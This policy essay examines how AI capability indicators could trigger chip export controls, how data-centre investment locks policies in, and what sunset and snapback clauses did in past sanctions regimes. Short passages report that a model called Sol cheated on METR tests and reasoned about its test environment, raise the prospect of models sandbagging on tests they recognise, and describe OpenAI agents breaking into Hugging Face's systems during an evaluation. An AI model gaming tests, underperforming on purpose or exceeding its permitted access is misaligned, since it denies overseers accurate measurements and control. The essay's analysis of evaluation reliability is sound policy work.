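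OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a human two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed the kinds of task they give the agents, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The same report puts the rise in OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's capability index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. That difference of about 17 per cent is far smaller than the doubling METR found at Anthropic, though the periods and models differ.

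TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cautions that more research activity does not by itself show faster scientific progress. OpenAI wants the law to require laboratories to publish such indicators. Publication would help, but basing a trigger on these figures alone would be risky because the company being measured also chooses the method.

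AI companies currently want high scores. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, they compete over time horizons, and investors study the results. If a high score brought costly restrictions, some companies would want low ones. A company could submit a weaker version of its model, give it less time to reason or delay a release. The model's behaviour could also distort the result. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in real use. Sol cheated in ways that could raise its score, but a developer could also train a model to do badly on tests it recognises.

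### Making a trigger harder to fool

One way to reduce false alarms is to require several indicators to agree. Suppose three indicators each have a 20 per cent chance of giving a false alarm, and two must agree. If their errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 10 per cent. If they always err together, it stays at 20 per cent. AI tests often share weaknesses, since most use tidy tasks that a computer can grade, so the indicators should cover different abilities. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles that show where a model is strong and where it fails, which a single average hides.

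A trigger can also use the top or bottom of an estimate's range instead of its midpoint. If a 24-hour trigger were met as soon as the top of the range passed 24 hours, Opus 4.6 would have met it in February 2026, and Sol would have met it in June even with cheating counted as failure. If the bottom of the range had to pass 24 hours, neither would have met it. Congress should use the top of the range if it thinks a late control would do more harm than a needless one, and the bottom if it thinks the opposite.

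Independent evaluators make manipulation harder, but they need legal rights. METR receives free computing credits but no money from AI companies. OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about Sol's risks that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A statute could guarantee evaluators access to unreleased models and let them publish whether a threshold had been met, even if the evidence stayed secret. Evaluators would also need money for harder tests. A time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, which is short compared with the time a chip control needs. However, METR took months to add longer tasks.

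Events outside the laboratory can also be evidence of what AI can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI says its safety research grew significantly faster after it responded to the incident. A break-in shows that a model has a dangerous ability, whatever its test scores. But a year without incidents doesn't show that AI is harmless, and an incident may come too late to trigger a control that takes 18 months to work.

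All these safeguards can fail at once, as they might have between May and November, when the best-known measure had reached its limit. A scheduled review gives officials a chance to act on incomplete evidence or replace a test that no longer works.

### Evidence that progress is slower than forecast

A trigger for loosening controls needs different evidence, because test scores stop rising once models complete nearly every task, even if the models keep improving. Officials should therefore count a flat score as evidence of slow progress only if the best models still fail many of the tasks.

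Early signs of a slowdown have misled people before. METR put GPT-5's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task it could complete four times in five, at 25 minutes. One reader in the online thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called this strong evidence against the AI 2027 scenario, which projected a horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so on this measure the scenario was too fast by only months.

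The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November figure was one doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year, so growth had not yet slowed.

The best argument that AI is progressing more slowly than benchmarks suggest comes from its performance on real work. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for problems such as ambiguous instructions. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. If the gap stayed constant, AI's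 performance on real work would lag behind its benchmark results but improve just as fast.

However, according to Naam, OpenAI's horizon on real tasks rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. That is only a few months of one company's data. The success rate would also understate progress if researchers gave their agents harder work as the agents improved. An evaluator could correct for this by giving each new model the same sample of past research tasks, kept secret from the developers.

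Tasks that require judgment may provide another test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If chip controls are based on a forecast that AI will soon do research without human help, two years without improvement on such tasks would be good evidence against that forecast. But these tests need human graders, who may disagree or change their standards.

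Whatever the indicator, legislators should record the forecast when they adopt the control, so that officials can later judge whether progress has been slower than forecast. The March 2026 essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, for example, reports its author's earlier forecast for the end of 2026, which was a median time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. A trigger for loosening the control could require the whole range of the measured result to fall below 15 hours. Sol's 11.3 hours would not have met that condition, because its range extended to 40 hours. By November, Astra's horizon of about a working week was near the top of the forecast.

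## Does spending lock the policy in? Computing megaprojects and industrial subsidies

Investment can make a policy hard to end even when the law is flexible, unlike Jackson–Vanik or the Cuba embargo. If evaluators showed convincingly that AI progress was slower than the forecast behind a race policy, BIS could remove a licence requirement within days. But companies would still have the data centres, power contracts and debts they had acquired because of the forecast, and firms and towns would still rely on that investment.

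### Private money and public support

Most of the money is private. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion in their January plans, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They have also signed contracts for much more than they have spent. Counting Oracle, their commitments to future leases and purchases exceed $3 trillion, according to IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*, which cites an October count by Bloomberg. Bloomberg's July total for the four alone was nearly $2.4 trillion, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*.

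These totals are hard to interpret. They include content licences and consumer hardware, and *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) shows that each company counts differently. For example, Alphabet includes open purchase orders, while Amazon leaves out routine orders it can generally cancel. The table gives figures in billions of dollars, with commitments and leases as of 30 September 2026. Microsoft plans to spend $170 billion this year but published no comparable total for its commitments.

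| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 924 | 131 |
| Amazon | 220 | 254 | 165 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 455 | 356 |

AI developers have also made large promises. In February OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. In July that figure was reportedly set to rise to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*), and a company presentation that month reportedly put it at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Anthropic's prospectus lists commitments of $542–567 billion, some lasting 20 years (UA.News, *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*). Much of this money is counted twice, because a developer's payments to Amazon or Microsoft help to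 cover those companies' spending on data centres.

In September Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus sites in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

Direct public support is much smaller. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, less than a fifth of what the four companies spent in the third quarter of 2026. The act also created a tax credit worth 25 per cent of the investment in a factory, and Congress raised the credit to 35 per cent in 2025. To qualify, a company must begin construction by the end of 2026.

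The government also offers land, power and loans. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. That November it lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years.

If the forecast proved wrong, the government could therefore end its own support at a moderate cost. The greater risk is that private companies would use their influence to keep that support or ask for more.

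### When finishing is right

Suppose a project has already cost 60, needs another 40 to finish and will then return 50. It will lose 50 overall, but finishing it is still right because spending the remaining 40 will return 50. If the expected return falls to 30, stopping is right. The 60 is gone in both cases. Continuing because of it is the sunk-cost fallacy, and abandoning a project only because it will never recover that money is equally a mistake.

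A government may therefore be right to keep funding a half-built chip factory after AI progress has slowed. Officials need to know what the factory will be worth under the new forecast and what it will cost to finish, and they can't work out either from the amount already spent.

Lock-in proper is different from the fallacy because it changes the cost of stopping. Let *V* be the expected return from finishing, *R* the remaining cost, *E* the cost of getting out, such as penalties, and *A* what the owner could get for the unfinished assets. Finishing is right when

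*V* > *R* + *A* − *E*.

In the example with a return of 30, a penalty of 15 for stopping would make finishing the better choice, since finishing loses 10 and stopping loses 15. If the return is instead 50 and there is no penalty, but the owner can sell the half-finished project for 20, stopping is better.

However, a penalty transfers money from one company to another, and the country loses only the real resources that go to waste. A firm may therefore be right to finish a data centre that the country would be better off without. A government that adopts the firm's calculation will continue projects too often.

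### How investment makes a policy harder to end

Power contracts are among the longest commitments. Alphabet's energy agreements last from three to 26 years, according to Sean, and some require payments until 2054. Alphabet generally has to pay for a minimum amount of power, used or not, and owes a substantial fee if it ends an agreement early. At the end of 2025 it had also guaranteed up to $5.7 billion of its power suppliers' equipment purchases, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in its accounts. Some of Meta's future leases will run for 30 years.

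Companies used to pay for most of this from their profits. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in, Finance.ua reports. Those three companies, along with Microsoft and Oracle, issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Debt increases lock-in because lenders must be paid even if demand for AI disappoints. Selling shares creates less lock-in because a company never has to repay its ordinary shareholders. Alphabet (2026) reported raising about $49.5 billion in June from ordinary and preferred shares, partly for AI infrastructure.

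A few suppliers depend heavily on a few customers. The brokerage Bernstein values OpenAI's agreements at about $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft and $138 billion for Amazon, according to IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. OpenAI cannot yet pay such sums from its own income. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If investors lost confidence in the forecast, the damage would spread well beyond OpenAI.

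A government may then decide that a firm is too important to fail. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure. She soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI, which was an easy promise to make while lenders were still eager.

The government has already gone further with Intel, the main American company that makes advanced chips in its own factories. In August 2025 it turned $8.9 billion of promised support into a stake of about 10 per cent. As a shareholder, it now stands to lose money if it adopts a policy that hurts Intel.

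Local jobs probably create less lock-in for data centres than for chip factories. Building a data centre takes thousands of workers, but running one takes few. Much of the local support may therefore disappear when construction ends, whereas a chip factory employs people for decades.

Investment can create pressure for either tighter or looser export controls. Companies that buy chips gain if Nvidia has to serve American customers first, and in 2025 Microsoft backed a bill to require this, the GAIN AI Act. But if AI demand levelled off, chipmakers would have unsold stock and press harder to sell it to China. Spending could therefore lock in subsidies and cheap power while weakening chip export controls.

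### What research says about failing projects

The psychologist Barry Staw gave the problem its usual name, escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), he asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research. The other half learned that a previous executive had made the choice. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

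Students who had made a bad choice themselves gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave between about $8 million and $9.5 million. The management scholar Michael Bowen objected in 1987 that this was not clearly an error, since a struggling division might need more money. But his objection applies to both groups that saw bad results, and only the group responsible for the first choice gave so much.

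A classroom experiment is weak evidence about how governments handle money, but Staw found a similar pattern in banks. For *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), he, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after their senior managers changed. For AI race policies, this suggests that the officials who made the original forecast should not be the only ones to review it. The bank result is also consistent with the finding that federal programmes are more likely to end after a change in political control.

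Original estimates for large projects tend to be unreliable. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compared planned and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten went over budget, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. A later study by the same three found that new rail lines carried, on average, only about half as many passengers as forecast.

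A cost overrun can reverse the decision in the earlier example. If a project planned at 100 costs 128, and all the extra cost comes after the first 60 is spent, the remaining cost is 68. Finishing it for a return of 50 would then be wrong, but officials who use the old estimate of 40 would still finish it.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues think many planners deliberately underestimate costs to get projects approved. Critics such as Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui reply that comparing final costs with early budgets exaggerates the errors, because the early budgets were for a different and usually smaller project. Even if the critics are right, finishing a project often costs more than officials first expected.

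### Minuteman after the missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

In September 1961, the intelligence agencies used photographs from the new reconnaissance satellites to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The forecast had been wrong by a factor of at least 20. Yet the administration did not reduce Minuteman, the missile programme that had grown in those years. It had planned about 600 missiles in the spring of 1961 and later settled on 1,000, which were all in place by 1967.

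The historian Desmond Ball argues in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that the final number of missiles, 1,000, owed much to bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. It looked restrained because some Air Force plans called for several thousand. Factories and bases were also ready, and Kennedy had promised voters a stronger force.

The United States had good reasons to build some of the missiles regardless of the gap. Minuteman used solid fuel and sat in protected silos, so it was cheaper to run and more likely to survive an attack than the older Atlas and Titan I. The Pentagon retired those two by 1965 and cancelled a train-mounted version of Minuteman. The correction therefore changed what the country built but did not reduce the total.

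The build-up may also have made the original fear come true. The Soviet Union expanded its own force rapidly in the 1960s and had more long-range missiles than the United States by about 1970. It had other reasons to expand, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, but a race policy based on a mistaken forecast can still provoke a rival into racing.

### Strategic Computing and the Super Collider

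In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, used the threat of Japanese leadership to win support for its Strategic Computing Initiative the following year. The initiative promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman tell the initiative's history in *Strategic Computing* (2002).

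The technology fell short of the plan. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that the prevailing approach to AI would work, and he cut its funding sharply. Later managers moved money towards faster computers. By 1993 the initiative had faded away without a formal cancellation. The Fifth Generation project had ended a year earlier with little commercial success.

DARPA stopped before there was proof that Japan had failed. It could do so because the money went out in many research contracts, mostly to universities and companies that had other work, and because its managers normally stay only a few years. Schwartz had not made the original promises. There was also no half-finished plant to defend, and researchers could apply much of what they had learned to other work.

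Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, when it was already partly built. President Reagan had approved the giant particle accelerator in 1987, partly to restore American leadership in a field where Europe was catching up. The plan called for an 87-kilometre ring under Texas, and the estimated cost rose from about $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion. By the time of the cancellation, the government had spent about $2 billion and completed more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

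In 1993 Congress had to decide whether the collider's discoveries were worth about another $9 billion. Physicists could reasonably say yes, but the $2 billion already spent was not a reason to continue or to cancel. It did not sway most members of the House, who voted 280 to 150 against the project in June.

In the same week, a proposal to cancel the space station failed in the House by one vote, although NASA had spent several times as much on it. The station had partners in Europe, Japan and Canada and contractors in many states, while the collider had few foreign contributors. About 25 states had competed to host the collider, but after Texas won in 1988 the others had less reason to support it. By 1993 Texas had also lost powerful supporters in Washington, including President Bush. The two cases suggest that the amount already spent mattered less than how many people still expected to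 benefit.

Modern chip subsidies are more widely spread than the collider was, and AI companies have customers in every state. The subsidies would be harder to cancel for the same reason the space station was.

### Why AI spending may lock in less than it seems

AI chips age much faster than tunnels or missile silos. Fitzgerald reports that about 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. In 2025, Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Companies must therefore decide every few years whether to replace most of their equipment, and a lower forecast would affect those decisions without any new law.

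The other 35 per cent of Alphabet's spending went on data centres with expected lives of seven to 40 years. These buildings can also run ordinary cloud services or existing AI models. A company that stops after finishing a few halls can still use them, whereas a partly built particle accelerator is worthless to a physicist. New power stations can serve homes and factories.

Resale values are less reassuring because, if the forecast failed, owners would all want to sell chips or rent out space at once, and prices would fall just when companies needed the money. Bernstein thinks the large cloud companies face limited short-term risk, but it worries more about specialist firms that rent out AI chips, because they borrow at high cost and need constant demand.

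Many headline commitments are also easier to reduce than they look. Bernstein estimates that OpenAI's disclosed contracts will cost $614 billion by 2030 if all go ahead, but notes that delays and cancellations could lower the total. Most payments fall due only as suppliers deliver capacity. Meta has committed up to $14.7 billion for cloud services, but need not pay the full amount if the provider finds another customer. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late.

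Politicians can turn against the build-out too. Texas had welcomed data centres for years, but by August 2026 it had received requests to connect projects needing an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the highest demand its main grid had met by 2025. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and a halt to new grid approvals.

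Under the first pause, the grid operator could stop only projects of at least 75 megawatts that were seeking to connect to its network, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Smaller projects and those with their own power plants could go ahead. On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, which many of those projects also need. FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* reports that he wants the next legislature to "eliminate any financial incentives for data centers".

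The pause shows that a state can interrupt new investment while billions of dollars are waiting. It is weaker evidence that a government can end old investment, because existing data centres kept running. The pause came when residents were worried about water and electricity bills and an election was near, and it had nothing to do with a forecast of AI progress. Policy experts quoted in *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) doubted that the audit would slow growth much.

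The industry has organised in response to the pause, which has no fixed end date and depends on an audit that the grid operator expected to finish in December. The law firm Holland & Knight announced in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Environmental Permitting* (2026) that it had set up a Texas Data Center Association to give companies a "coordinated voice" before the legislature meets in January.

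Texas also wants data centres to pay for their own grid connections and sign contracts with long-term minimum bills, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). Such contracts protect households from paying for unneeded power lines if AI demand is lower than expected. But a company that owes the minimum bill whether or not it uses the power has one more reason to keep its data centre running.

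## Does a known end date weaken a control?

A foreign government subject to a control, like a company signing a 20-year power contract, has to guess how long the policy will last. Supporters of durable controls object that with a sunset clause, China would know how long it has to hold out. Chinese buyers could stock up before the control began, make do until it ended, and offer concessions just before the renewal vote. American allies and companies would hesitate to spend money complying with a rule that might soon expire.

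The opposite argument is that a permanent control gives China more reason to build substitutes. Suppose that a substitute costs *F* to develop, takes *N* years and then saves *S* a year for as long as the control lasts. If the control lasts *T* years, and leaving interest aside, the substitute is worth developing when

*S*(*T* − *N*) > *F*.

An investment that costs 40, takes five years to complete and then saves ten a year pays off only if the control lasts more than nine years. A five-year control would therefore discourage the investment, while a permanent one would encourage it.

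But this works only if China believes the end date. If Congress renews a five-year control each time with probability *w*, the control lasts another 5*w*/(1 − *w*) years on average after its first term. The substitute is worth developing if *w* is above about 44 per cent. American officials kept contested anti-dumping duties about 76 per cent of the time, so a Chinese planner might well expect renewal and develop the substitute anyway.

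A known end date matters mainly for slow, expensive substitutes such as new chip plants. Cheap, quick substitutes are worth having under almost any control, even a short one. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's low costs to better memory management and artificially generated training data, neither of which requires a new factory.

### Iran's staggered end dates

In July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231. Most of the restrictions had end dates. The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* lists them. The table gives the main ones, along with the UN's date for the end of the resolution.

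| Date | What ended or was due to end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN embargo on most conventional arms sales |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on ballistic missiles |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including the procedure for restoring UN sanctions |
| January 2026 | Limits on how many older centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) Iran could run, and on testing and making advanced ones |
| January 2031 | Limits on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much it could keep |
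| January 2036 | Monitoring of centrifuge production |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium mines and mills |

According to *What Is the Iran Nuclear Deal?*, opponents said these dates would only delay an Iranian bomb, while sanctions relief gave Iran money to support terrorism. The Bipartisan Policy Center pointed out that by the eighth year Iran could make and stockpile centrifuges up to 17 times as efficient as those it was then running. Iran could therefore obey the deal, collect the benefits and later expand its programme lawfully. Defenders could reply that a delay of ten or 15 years was valuable and that Iran was unlikely to accept permanent limits.

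This criticism was never properly tested, because the United States left the deal in May 2018 and Iran began breaking the limits in July 2019, before any of the dates in the table. By August 2025 Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, according to the British, French and German governments. Once American sanctions had returned, Iran had little reason to wait for the limits to expire, and it could have broken permanent limits just as easily.

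The end dates were also less binding on the sanctioning side than they appeared. The EU was due to lift its remaining nuclear sanctions on Iran in October 2023 but kept them because Iran was not complying. When the UN missile restrictions ended that month, Valerie Lincy of the Wisconsin Project told The Iran Primer that Iran had "long flouted" them.

### Snapback reverses the default

The Security Council normally needs nine votes out of 15 to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran from new sanctions. The deal's "snapback" procedure got round this by requiring a vote to keep the old sanctions off. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) sets out the steps:

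1. A party that believed another was seriously breaking the deal could complain to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to settle the matter.
2. If the commission failed, the party could notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day clock.
3. If no member proposed a resolution to continue sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.
4. If the Council did not adopt that resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions returned automatically.

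After a complaint, the sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that continuation, but Russia and China could not use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning. The resolution also cancelled its own end date if the sanctions returned first. Without a complaint, the relief would have become permanent on 18 October 2025.

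Only a party to the Iran nuclear deal could start the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. When the United States tried in August 2020, most other Security Council members said it no longer qualified because it had left the deal two years earlier.

Britain, France and Germany had begun the complaints process in January 2020 but suspended it. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before snapback would have expired. That left enough time for the process to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. They had offered to extend the resolution if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency on how inspections might resume, but the agreement set no deadlines.

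On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief and nine voted against. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the resolution for six months failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The UN Secretariat says the sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the power to restore them would have ended.

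The deadline gave Iran a date to wait for, but it also pushed the three European governments to use a power they had held in reserve for more than five years. Those governments were under other pressure too, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June and Iran had then shut out inspectors.

Restoring the sanctions proved easier than monitoring them. Russia told the Council that "there has been no snapback" and considers the matter closed since 18 October 2025. In June 2026 the permanent members were still arguing about whether the sanctions were in force, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The committee meant to oversee the sanctions had no chair. In September Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel of experts meant to investigate violations, although 11 members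 voted for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

The sanctions could return without a vote, but restoring the panel required one. A chip control that returned automatically would have the same weakness if BIS then had to ask Congress for the money to enforce it.

### What a yearly vote on China's tariffs did to investment

From 1980, China kept normal American tariff rates only through yearly Jackson–Vanik waivers. Its access to those rates became permanent soon after it joined the WTO in December 2001. Tariffs hardly changed, so economists could study the effect of removing the yearly threat of higher ones.

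Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, start from the fact that a Chinese company had to spend money to enter the American market and could not recover it if tariffs jumped, which gave it a reason to wait. The average tariff in 2000 was 4 per cent but would have been 31 per cent if China had lost its status, and the threatened increase varied widely between industries. If the threat had been holding back investment, exports should have grown most after 2001 in the industries where the threatened increase was largest.

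The study found this pattern for 2000 to 2005, but only in industries where companies faced substantial costs to start exporting. The pattern remained after the economists accounted for transport costs, actual tariffs and each sector's own growth trend. They estimate that removing the threat explains about a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States, and that it benefited American consumers as much as a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points would have.

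Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, applied a similar comparison to American jobs. They compared employment before and after the change in industries where the gap between the normal and threatened tariffs was large and in industries where it was small. Most of the variation in the gap came from tariffs that Congress had set in 1930, so legislators could not have chosen them to protect industries that were declining in 2000. An industry at the 75th percentile of the gap lost about 8 per cent more of its jobs than one at the 25th. In the European Union, which had given China secure access in 1980, the gap between the American tariffs did not predict job losses.

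Companies had said much the same. A representative of the toymaker Mattel told Congress that the risk of China losing its status might be small, but that a 70 per cent duty on toys would be catastrophic. From 1990 to 2001, an average of 38 per cent of House members voted against renewal each year.

Importers also bought ahead. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024) find in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* that trade rose before each renewal decision and fell once the status was safe. They estimate that traders put the chance of non-renewal at only about 3.2 per cent a year. Over ten years, however, that means a 28 per cent chance of losing the status at least once, a serious risk for someone building a factory.

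Later research disputes how much changed in 2001. Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Policy Dynamics*, conclude that the perceived risk of losing the status fell between 1986 and 1992 and changed little afterwards. They attribute part of the later boom to a slow response to the tariff cut of 1980. This is hard to rule out because the industries with the largest gaps in 2000 were broadly those whose tariffs had fallen furthest in 1980, so both explanations predict growth in the same industries. The European comparison cannot separate the two explanations either, because a delayed response to an American tariff cut would also show up mainly in America. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. The surge in buying before each decision is better evidence that a vote can change behaviour even when it always ends in renewal.

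### Twenty-seven vetoes every six months

The EU has to renew its sanctions on Russia every six months, and all 27 member states must agree. If each government had an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, about one renewal in four would fail. In practice, governments that threaten to refuse have settled for concessions.

Hungary held up the January 2025 renewal of EU sanctions on Russia until it received assurances about its energy supply, Payne and Bayer reported for Reuters. A lapse could have unfrozen Russian assets that the EU was using to help Ukraine. In March Hungary three times vetoed the renewal of a list of more than 2,400 people and businesses before giving way, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU renews sanctions on Russia after being held to ransom* (2025). It got three names removed. Before the June renewal, officials made contingency plans in case Hungary refused,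 according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU leaders agree to prolong Russia sanctions* (2025). In March 2026 Hungary and Slovakia again held out almost to the deadline and demanded that the EU remove several oligarchs from the list, according to Polskie Radio's *EU prolongs individual Russia sanctions for six months* (2026).

All these renewals went through, and three names out of more than 2,400 is a small loss. But the frequent votes gave two governments regular chances to demand concessions. Euronews (2025) reported that Denmark proposed renewing the sanctions every 12 months to reduce these chances, and that the proposal failed. In December 2025 the EU froze Russia's central bank assets indefinitely under an emergency economic power that needed only a qualified majority, much as American presidents used IEEPA to keep export controls in force after the EAA expired.

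The unanimity rule causes trouble even without an end date. *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia* (Liboreiro and Bertuzzi, 2026) describes how veto threats considerably weakened a package of new sanctions in July 2026. A vote in Congress on chip controls would have fewer possible holdouts, though a committee chair or a few senators could still demand favours. Reversing the default, as snapback did, would give that power to those who want to keep the restrictions. If European sanctions continued until all 27 governments agreed to end them, a single government could keep them in force after the reasons for them had gone.

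### Waiting, stockpiling and chips

The objection that a target can wait out a control is strongest when the government imposing it wants a concession. Russia, for example, can hope to outlast European sanctions without leaving Ukraine. Chip controls are meant to cause delay, so if China spends five years waiting for one to end, the control has achieved much of its purpose. Waiting would defeat that purpose only if the period that mattered came after the end date, and judging whether it will again depends on the forecast.

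The trade studies suggest that uncertainty about whether a chip control will last has the opposite effect from uncertainty about access to American chips. If a control might end, a Chinese chipmaker has a reason to hold back, because it could build a factory just before Nvidia returns to the market. A Chinese AI developer that might lose access to American chips has a reason to avoid relying on them and to support domestic suppliers. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 created uncertainty about access.

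After Trump approved the H200, Chinese officials called emergency meetings and told technology companies to pause their orders, although the companies wanted millions of chips, according to Khawam. The government later approved some purchases with conditions. Khawam thinks it was reluctant to depend further on a supply that Washington had already used against China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the refusals "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Both explanations fit the evidence. Either way, the state made the decision, so the estimates for private exporters are a poor guide to how strongly China would respond to an American sunset clause. Beijing has reportedly made companies buy domestic chips alongside imported ones, so it would probably keep building substitutes under any schedule.

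Stockpiling is a greater danger when a loosening has an end date than when a control has one. Buyers who know that restrictions will return on a known date, as with the suspended Affiliates Rule, have a strong reason to order early. Khawam reports that the January 2026 rule could have let China buy nearly 900,000 chips of the H200's class, roughly twice the expected output of Chinese factories that year. Cloud companies expect servers to last five or six years, so one year of unrestricted sales could supply Chinese developers through most of a five-year control. Nvidia's actual shipments were limited, but mainly because both governments slowed them.

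How a restored control treats existing orders also matters. Under Resolution 2231, restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to earlier contracts, provided that those contracts were consistent with both the deal and the old sanctions. A broader exemption for chips would encourage buyers to sign contracts for several years' supply whenever a control was suspended.

The worry about allies is harder to assess, because there is little direct evidence of what companies spend to comply with temporary controls. Chatham House says Washington's policy changes have made planning difficult for partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. But the executive branch made those changes at its own discretion, without any sunset clause. A Dutch equipment maker could probably plan more easily around a control that Congress had fixed for five years, especially if the law barred loosening it sooner,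 than around a permanent one that BIS might suspend in the next trade negotiation.
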